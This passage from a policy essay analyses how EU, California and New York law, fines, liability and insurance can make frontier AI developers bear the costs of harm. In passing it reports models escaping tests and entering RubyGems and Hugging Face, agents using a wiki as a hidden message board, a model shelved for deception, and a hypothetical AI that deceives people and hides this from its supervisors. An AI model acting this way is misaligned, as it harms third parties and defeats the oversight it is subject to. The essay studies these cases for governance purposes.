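Jain did not say which part of the framework the model had failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the written policy required the decision or managers just thought the model wasn't ready. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, she described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Such a model could harm strangers, but it would also annoy paying customers, so a developer has a commercial reason not to sell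 it. Shelving a model that did exactly what its customers asked, because some of them were fraudsters, would be stronger evidence that a company was accounting for harm to others.

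## Binding AI laws and their first enforcement

OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-6.1 Astra was not fit to release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to make such decisions, by ordering developers to withdraw models from the EU market. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also bind frontier developers, but they mostly require companies to publish their safety policies, follow them and report serious accidents.

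### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Any company that offers one in the EU must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that all the leading models exceed.

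Article 55 sets out the heavier duties, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* gives the text of most of them. The developer must:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders

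Under the second duty, a developer that publishes everything but leaves a serious risk untreated has still broken the law. But the Act sets no specific limit on how much risk may remain, so the Commission, and eventually the courts, will have to decide.

A Code of Practice supplies much of the detail. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, academics and campaigners, and the European Commission endorsed it in 2025. The Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and that the last applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. A signatory to that chapter writes its own safety policy, sends it to the AI Office, and reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

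Developers must meet the duties in Article 55 whether or not they sign the code. Under activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a developer may rely on the code to show that it meets them until a European technical standard replaces it. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign in 2025, so Meta must prove its compliance without the code.

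Under *Article 93* of the Act, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before ordering a measure. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. A company that later broke that commitment would be violating a formal decision. This arrangement is close to the commitments with penalties that Han and colleagues modelled.

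### California's and New York's laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety policy and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers.

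SB 53 lets a company change its policy at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company can be punished for breaching the policy, but it decides what the policy requires.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban and follows SB 53 closely, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

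| Question | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The company offering the model | The developer | The developer |
| To whom? | The Commission, through its AI Office | The attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | The attorney general and a new state office |
| Must it inform and explain? | Yes, including when the AI Office asks | Yes, through published documents and incident reports | Yes, in much the same way |
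| Can the forum judge it by a standard that it cannot rewrite? | Yes, though the standard is broad | Only in part, since the company writes the policy | Only in part, for the same reason |
| What can happen to it? | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal or recall of the model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three laws create an independent forum, which the joint pledges lack, but only the EU's can require a developer to be more careful than it has chosen to be.

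### What the fines are worth to a developer

In the worked example, a developer saved $20.5 million by breaking its pledge, so a fine would deter it only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeded that amount.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* notes that this means the whole corporate group's turnover, which puts the maximum fine for Google's parent company above $10 billion. The table assumes a developer with turnover of $10 billion and the largest possible fine in each case. The table includes a bill by Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz that would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026).

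| Law or bill | Largest fine | What it would take to outweigh $20.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $300 million | A 7% chance of being caught |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 21 violations if the state is certain to catch them, or 205 at a 10% chance |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million each | 8 violations if the state is certain to catch them, or about 70 at a 10% chance |
| Warner–Schatz bill | $250,000 per violation per day | 82 days if the board is certain to catch it, or 820 at a 10% chance |

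The maximum European fine is high enough to deter any developer with turnover above about $6.8 billion, even if the chance of being caught is only 10%. Actual fines may be lower, because the Commission must keep them proportionate and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce them. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the developer in the table would need to face a 68% chance of being caught for the fine to deter it.

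Losing access to the market could cost more than the fine. A developer that earned $2 billion a year in the EU would lose about $230 million in sales if the Commission kept its model off the market for six weeks.

The state fines are too small to deter this breach by themselves, unless a court counts one cut in safety spending as dozens of violations. They may still matter because customers, staff and investors would learn from an attorney general's public finding about a breach they could not have discovered themselves. SB 53 also penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, so developers face less legal risk if they stay silent or vague than if they lie.

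### Fines for carelessness and payment for harm

None of the three laws makes a developer pay for the harm its models cause. Each penalizes breaches of duty, so a developer may owe a fine for breaking the rules even if its model does no harm. A developer that complies fully owes no fine, even if its model causes a disaster.

The AI Act comes closest to charging developers for harm, because the Commission has to consider the gravity of a breach when it sets the fine. But the fine is capped, so in the worst cases it can fall far short of the harm. If the developer in the table broke the Act and caused $10 billion of damage, its fine would be at most 3% of the damage, and the victims would get none of it. Gao reports that anyone may complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach. A pensioner who loses her savings to a phishing message could therefore complain, but the office can't award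 her compensation.

Her loss may not be the kind of harm these rules cover anyway. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. A thousand separate scams that took $50,000 each would total only $50 million. The European code concentrates on biological and similar weapons, loss of control of a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Ordinary fraud is at best a borderline case.

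However, a rule can reduce harm without charging the developer for it. If the Commission required the developer in the worked example to spend $46 million on safety, expected harm would fall from $200 million to $10 million, the same as under a perfect tax. Outsiders would still bear most of the remaining $10 million. Under SB 53, the same developer could comply with the law while following a policy it wrote itself that costs $16 million.

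### The AI Office's first requests

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after that year ended, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials had been "very cooperative" before the requests.

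The requests went to more than 30 companies. Some concerned safety and security and others copyright and transparency, and most went to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer can be fined merely for refusing to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. A company that has skimped on testing therefore has to admit it or risk a second penalty, which should make detection more likely.

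In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about models that had broken out of tests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient. Officials wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies ran models in environments that the models could not escape.

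This is the closest so far to a direct comparison between a voluntary and a binding duty, because the same officials asked the same two companies about the same incidents, first as a request and then as a legal requirement. The companies' replies are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much more they disclosed the second time. But under a pledge, officials could not have compelled a second answer when the first was inadequate.

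Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people who told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. It has not fined anyone or restricted a model.

A fine could take years. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft of the AI Act's procedural rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The restarts would keep a company from escaping a fine by stalling,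 but a developer may have replaced the offending model several times before it pays.

A legal duty to report has also failed at least once. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. The duty was already binding in May, though nobody could yet fine a company for ignoring it. Outside researchers made the incident public in September.

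OpenAI did report a later case, in which its agents used a wiki based in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about what the company would do next. This suggests that officials are reading the reports, which none of the joint pledges required anyone to do.

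### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence, because the breaches happened during tests and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around when a company puts something on sale. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

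The Commission answers that the duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it requires developers to address risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. That wording would have little purpose if the exemption covered everything a developer does before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Its drafters probably had planned trials in mind, though, and a model that broke into Hugging Face by itself was not taking part in one.

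The defence is weaker for a model already on sale. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If OpenAI was already selling that version in the EU, it could not easily claim the model was still in the laboratory.

If the companies win this argument, the Act will have much the same gap as the 2023 White House pledge and will not protect the people whose systems the models entered. The Commission could still investigate whether the companies' policies for their released models were good enough.

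### SB 53 in its first year

California's attorney general appears to have brought no case under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The Midas Project tried to prompt one in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own policy required for models with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the policy's wording had been ambiguous.

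The dispute shows how hard it may be to enforce a policy that the accused company wrote. If the wording is unclear, the company has the best evidence of what it meant, and it can correct the text afterwards. But OpenAI had to defend its reading against a legal standard, with a possible fine if it was wrong, whereas before 2026 a critic could only have complained that the company had broken a promise.

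SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, physical injury, or a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. Another covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the breach to California.

### The designs before Congress

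Several federal bills from late 2026 would give an American body powers closer to the Commission's. They differ mainly in who examines a model and when. The SAFE AI Act would rely on government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent evaluators. The Warner–Schatz bill would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these designed around the period before internal use, when several of the summer's breaches would have been easiest to prevent. It wouldn't rule out such breaches, because an evaluator's own test could go wrong in the same way. Private evaluators would be easier to recruit than government ones, though the Gujarat experiment suggests that companies shouldn't choose or pay their own evaluators.

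The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would also bind a developer too poor to be deterred by a fine. But officials would have an incentive to be too cautious, because they get blamed for approving a dangerous model and seldom for delaying a useful one.

Senate negotiators have discussed a less detailed rule. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would put the burden of explanation on the companies, which have the information. The rule's effect would depend on what counts as reasonable. If officials judged that by the industry's usual practice, a careless industry would be held to a low standard.

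Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, released principles in October under which a government institute would write the standard instead. Government and outside testers would examine models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports. Her framework would give auditors the standard they lack under the White House accord, but it leaves the penalties for later.

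### Objections to binding rules

The dispute over testing is good evidence for the complaint that rules become outdated quickly. Legislators settled the AI Act's text in 2024 and built it around products on sale, but two years later the most alarming incidents came from models in tests. Gao reports that the EU has also had to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product.

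Pledges have gone out of date too, as the narrow scope of the 2023 commitments shows, so it is more useful to compare kinds of rule. A fixed figure such as 10^25 calculations goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing. A duty to assess and reduce serious risks can cover dangers that nobody had thought of in 2024, and the code of practice that supports it can change without a new law. But because the duty is broad, a company can't be sure beforehand what the Commission will accept.

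Critics also say that regulation protects large companies, which can afford lawyers. Evidence from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, partly supports this. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. A week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised market concentration by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

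SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid much of this problem by placing their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. This protects start-ups but leaves a gap, because a small company can also train or release a dangerous model. The AI Act gives small companies less protection. Its alternative maximum fine of €15 million is 75% of annual turnover for a company with a turnover of €20 million, although the Commission would struggle to call such a fine proportionate.

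The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a model there, wherever it is based, so a developer could not escape them by moving from Paris to San Francisco unless it also gave up its European customers. Companies can withhold particular products from the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, mainly over data protection. Europeans lost the use of those models but would still have been exposed to any harm that someone elsewhere did with them.

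The objection is stronger against rules on research, because a developer could move its riskiest experiments to a country that doesn't regulate them and sell only the finished model in Europe. Agents that escape from a test can easily cross borders, so governments have more reason to agree on rules for these experiments than to leave them unregulated, but no such agreement exists.

Box-ticking is a serious danger for laws that enforce a company's own policy. Once a breach can bring a fine, every ambitious promise becomes a legal risk, so the safest policy promises little. Companies can also separate what they promise from what the state can enforce. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The promise to pause that it weakened in 2026 was in the voluntary policy.

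The remedy is to examine the models as well as the paperwork. Under its 2026 rules on evaluations, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including its source code. It has not yet announced a compulsory evaluation. The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Cornelißen. California's workplace inspectors reduced injuries by visiting workplaces, and inspecting models is closer to that than reading safety policies is.

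Such evaluations require skilled staff. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. That is roughly one for each company that received a request in August, and most of those companies can pay far more for the same skills. Brando Benifei, who supports the Act, told Soares that the office needs more resources and expertise to act immediately.

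The office can also call on 60 outside experts, mostly academics, who advise it and can alert it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They held a special meeting in October about models escaping control. Outside advisers help the office judge which risks matter, but they are less useful for going through millions of test records to find out what a model did, which is how Anthropic found its own breaches.

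## Liability and insurance as ways to make developers pay

A regulator needs skilled staff to find dangers before they hurt anyone. Lawsuits rely on information from injured people, who usually know that something has harmed them and have a reason to complain. If they win, the developer pays for the harm, and the money goes to them, unlike a fine.

### Negligence and strict liability

Courts have two main rules for deciding who pays for an accident. Under negligence, the usual rule, a developer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, which courts keep mainly for especially dangerous activities, it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants courts or legislatures to treat advanced AI as another such activity.

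In the worked example, a developer could cause $10 billion of harm, and the best amount to spend on care was $46 million. If victims always sue and the developer can always pay, strict liability makes it bear all the harm, so it spends $46 million. It also spends $46 million under negligence if courts treat that amount as reasonable care. It then owes no damages, so its total cost is $46 million. If it spent less, it would have to pay for any harm, and its total expected cost would be more than $56 million. This is the standard result in the model Shavell describes.

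The remaining $10 million of expected harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence. A model that would earn the developer $50 million before these costs is therefore worth releasing under negligence but not under strict liability. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School counts this in favour of negligence, because developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* is the fullest recent reply to Weil, who would rather pay for those benefits with subsidies.

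Negligence is also harder for courts to apply. Under strict liability they need to measure only the harm, but under negligence they also have to work out how much care was reasonable and how much the developer took. If they accepted $16 million as reasonable because every developer spends about that, expected harm would stay at $200 million. But courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practice. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, although tugs did not yet generally carry them.

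In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) predicts that courts deciding negligence claims will ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the model at all. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts similarly ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Developers would then have little reason to invent better safety techniques. Strict liability would give them a reason to take any precaution that reduced damages by more than it cost.

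Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates negligence law. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and a court could apply the same reasoning to an AI model. He also found no case in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Each developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions.

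Victims may still struggle to prove that those precautions were inadequate, because most of the experts work for the developers, used to work for them or depend on them for access to models. To address this, Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule, under which a victim could put the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something that would be a crime or a serious wrong for a person to do. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful. The rule would give victims much of the benefit of strict liability, but with less certainty of winning.

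### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Shavell set out four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether the state or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. The table applies these factors to three kinds of AI harm.

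| | Phishing scams | A model breaks into a company's systems | A catastrophe costing trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk? | The developer | The developer | The developer, but nobody knows enough |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually | Usually | No |
| Will victims sue? | Rarely | Often, if they can identify the model | Only if the courts still function |
| Legal costs compared with the loss | High | Moderate | Low |

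Developers' better knowledge of their models is a reason to favour liability, because a court doesn't have to tell them which precautions to take. But they know more only if they keep looking for dangers, and lawsuits can discourage that. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, a victim's lawyer can use the record to show that the company knew. Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling for AI, because society relies on developers to discover the risks. He points out that strict liability would only partly help, since evidence that a company knew of a danger can still lead a jury to award higher damages.

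The chance that victims will sue is a reason to prefer liability for break-ins and regulation for phishing. If a thousand phishing victims each lose $50,000 and only 50 of them can trace the scam to a model and win in court, the developer, however rich, pays $2.5 million of the $50 million in harm, the same 5% as in the worked example. A court could correct for this by multiplying each award by 20, a remedy that Shavell describes for injurers who are hard to identify. Each successful victim would then receive $1 million, and the other 950 would receive nothing.

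Estimates that Shavell cites suggest that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Someone who has lost $2,000 won't bring a case that costs $50,000, even if a cheap filter would have prevented the loss. But the legal system incurs these costs only when harm happens, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones.

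The law may not compensate even the victims in the middle column, which looks like the best case for liability. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database without damaging it, so the owner has to spend heavily on investigation and protection. Tort law, the body of law under which injured people sue, generally doesn't cover these costs. Hugging Face could have the same difficulty recovering what it spent investigating OpenAI's models, though it also had data copied. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could fill the gap by borrowing from computer crime law.

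In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay, so each approach can make up for some of the other's failures.

### Developers that cannot pay

A developer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Suppose that a firm with $500 million in assets causes $10 billion of harm. The court can order it to pay $10 billion, but the firm can lose only $500 million. It therefore minimises

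x + p(x)·500

where the amounts are in millions of dollars. This is the same sum as for a developer that bears 5% of the harm, so the firm spends $16 million on safety and leaves a 2% chance of disaster. The full legal penalty makes it no more careful than a rule that charged it a twentieth of the damage.

The leading developers have far more than $500 million, but the harm could also be far more than $10 billion. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the release that risks the smaller disaster, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

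He argues that negligence works better near insolvency, because a careful firm can escape liability altogether. In the worked example, this is true for firms with more than about $3.7 billion. Under strict liability, a firm with $5 billion would spend $39 million on care, since it can lose only half of the $10 billion, and would expect to pay another $10 million in damages. Under negligence, it could take full care for $46 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper. A firm with less than about $3.7 billion does better under negligence by being careless and risking bankruptcy.

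A second example of Ramakrishnan's shows how quickly this advantage can disappear. A firm with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage. Basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk of that damage, advanced ones cost $50 million and leave 0.5%, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave 0.1%. Society does best with the comprehensive precautions. But the firm can lose only its assets, so the expected cost to it of taking basic precautions is $60 million, including the 1% risk of losing $5 billion. If courts accept the advanced precautions as reasonable, the firm will adopt them, because $50 million is less than $60 million. If courts insist on the comprehensive ones, it will take only the basic ones. A stricter standard of care can therefore make a firm of this size less careful.

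Bankruptcy may also lead a developer to take more risks after a first accident, because a developer that expects to lose everything in court can only survive by earning more. Ramakrishnan worries that such a developer would race even faster towards more powerful AI.

### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an enormous one, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to cover the larger risk.

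*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

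The general formula appears in Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that would be too large for anyone to compensate, which is $2 billion in the drug trial. C_P is the plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. Each participant suffered 1% of the total, so each gets 1% of N, or $20 million. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, E_P is 1. If an injury were only a fifth as closely connected as the average one, the plaintiff would get $4 million. The fraction is meant to stop developers from removing embarrassing small failures while leaving the catastrophic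 risk unchanged.

Near misses don't always happen. Suppose the failure in the drug trial had only a 10% chance of happening. A $2 billion award would then cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it created. The formula avoids this if C_T is the harm expected beforehand, which would be $1 million instead of $10 million. But each participant would then receive $200 million, and the total award would be $20 billion. The award has to grow as near misses become less likely, and eventually it exceeds what the developer can pay. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if developers expect few near misses.

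Readers of Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raised a related objection, that companies would learn to prevent small incidents without making large ones less likely. Weil agreed that this was a danger and said the formula should heavily weight the connection between the two. But someone has to estimate both that connection and the chance of a catastrophe, and he suggests doing so by testing what a model can do and how likely it is to do it. He also argues that any safety policy depends on such estimates, and that a jury will be better informed than a regulator because it will have seen how the system failed.

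American law also restricts punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The awards in the drug example are 200 times the compensation. The Court had upheld an award of more than 500 times the compensation in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. A statute could remove the need to prove recklessness, but any constitutional limit would still apply.

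The proposal also wouldn't make developers pay for some harms. A developer that publishes a model's weights might help foreign rivals catch up, which could push a third company into releasing something unsafe. No court would hold the first developer responsible for that. An American judgment would also have little effect on a developer whose assets are all in China, unless the two countries agreed to enforce each other's rulings.

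### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can spread a loss that would bankrupt one company. It can also preserve the incentive to take care if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. In the worked example, a fair premium for full cover would be $200 million for a developer that spends $16 million on safety, and $10 million for one that spends $46 million, so the developer would choose to spend $46 million. If the insurer couldn't see how much each developer spent and charged both the same, a fully insured developer would have no financial reason to spend anything on safety. Shavell explains that insurers usually respond by selling only partial cover, so that the customer still bears part of any loss.

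A judgment-proof firm won't choose to buy enough cover. The firm with $500 million would pay $56 million in safety spending and premiums if it were fully insured, but expects to pay only $26 million if it isn't. The extra $30 million would mostly protect other people, which is the main economic reason for making insurance compulsory. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. Under this proposal, a developer could not release a model unless an insurer sold it an affordable policy or investors put up the money instead. The insurer would in effect license the model, and would lose its own money if it was too lenient.

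Insurers may not want to cover harm from AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American market, has since introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. Such exclusions leave the loss with the company that bought the policy. That may make the company more careful if it has the money to cover the loss, but if it doesn't, its victims collect less.

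Nuclear law compromises by requiring operators to insure themselves up to a limit and leaving any loss above it to the state or the public. According to Weil, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggested that this might suit AI, in a system where lawsuits fill the gaps until regulation arrives. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, and regulators can require it, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe. A limit also recreates the problem that insurance is supposed to solve. If the law capped damages at $500 million, a developer with $100 billion would spend $16 million on safety, the same as the poor firm.

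Another way to fund compensation is to make rival developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. American banks pay for deposit insurance in a similar way. Victims would be much more likely to receive full compensation, and developers would have a reason to watch one another. But the firm that caused the disaster would still lose no more than it had. Its conduct would improve only if its rivals could see its weaknesses and act on them, which nuclear operators can do but AI developers mostly can't.

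### Lawsuits over chatbots

Most of the first suits against developers concern harm to people who used a chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including the claim that the chatbot was a defective product. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, so no jury decided how much care a developer owes.

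The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Their complaint and several later ones say that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a model a day before a Google product. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan takes the allegations as evidence that plaintiffs will investigate how developers make decisions, even when the model's behaviour alone might be enough to win the case.

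These cases are only partly about external harm, since the person who died was the customer. A suit filed in December 2025 is closer to a case of external harm. The estate of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her claims that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. She was not a subscriber who could take her business elsewhere, and her estate can make the developer pay only through the courts.

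Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. On 28 September he requested a temporary injunction (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026) from a state court in Highlands County (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

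An injunction would let a judge in one county decide how a company may develop models that people use all over the world. It would work more like a licence than like damages, since it wouldn't compensate anyone. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that rules should apply to the whole industry. OpenAI has a point about industry-wide rules, since an order against it alone would help its rivals whether or not they were safer.

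### New liability laws

In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. SB 358, a 2025 Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, shows how such a law could change what victims have to prove. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this from the user. Under the state's existing law, victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. The bill would instead make the developer pay if victims showed that the agent's conduct would be unlawful for a human, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

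The bill would not help the pensioner in the earlier phishing example, because the fraudster who cheated her intended the harm. She could sue him if she could find him. To make the developer pay as well, she would need to show that it should have done more to stop him.

In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly defines software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if it refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which may matter a great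 deal for AI systems whose behaviour surprises their makers.

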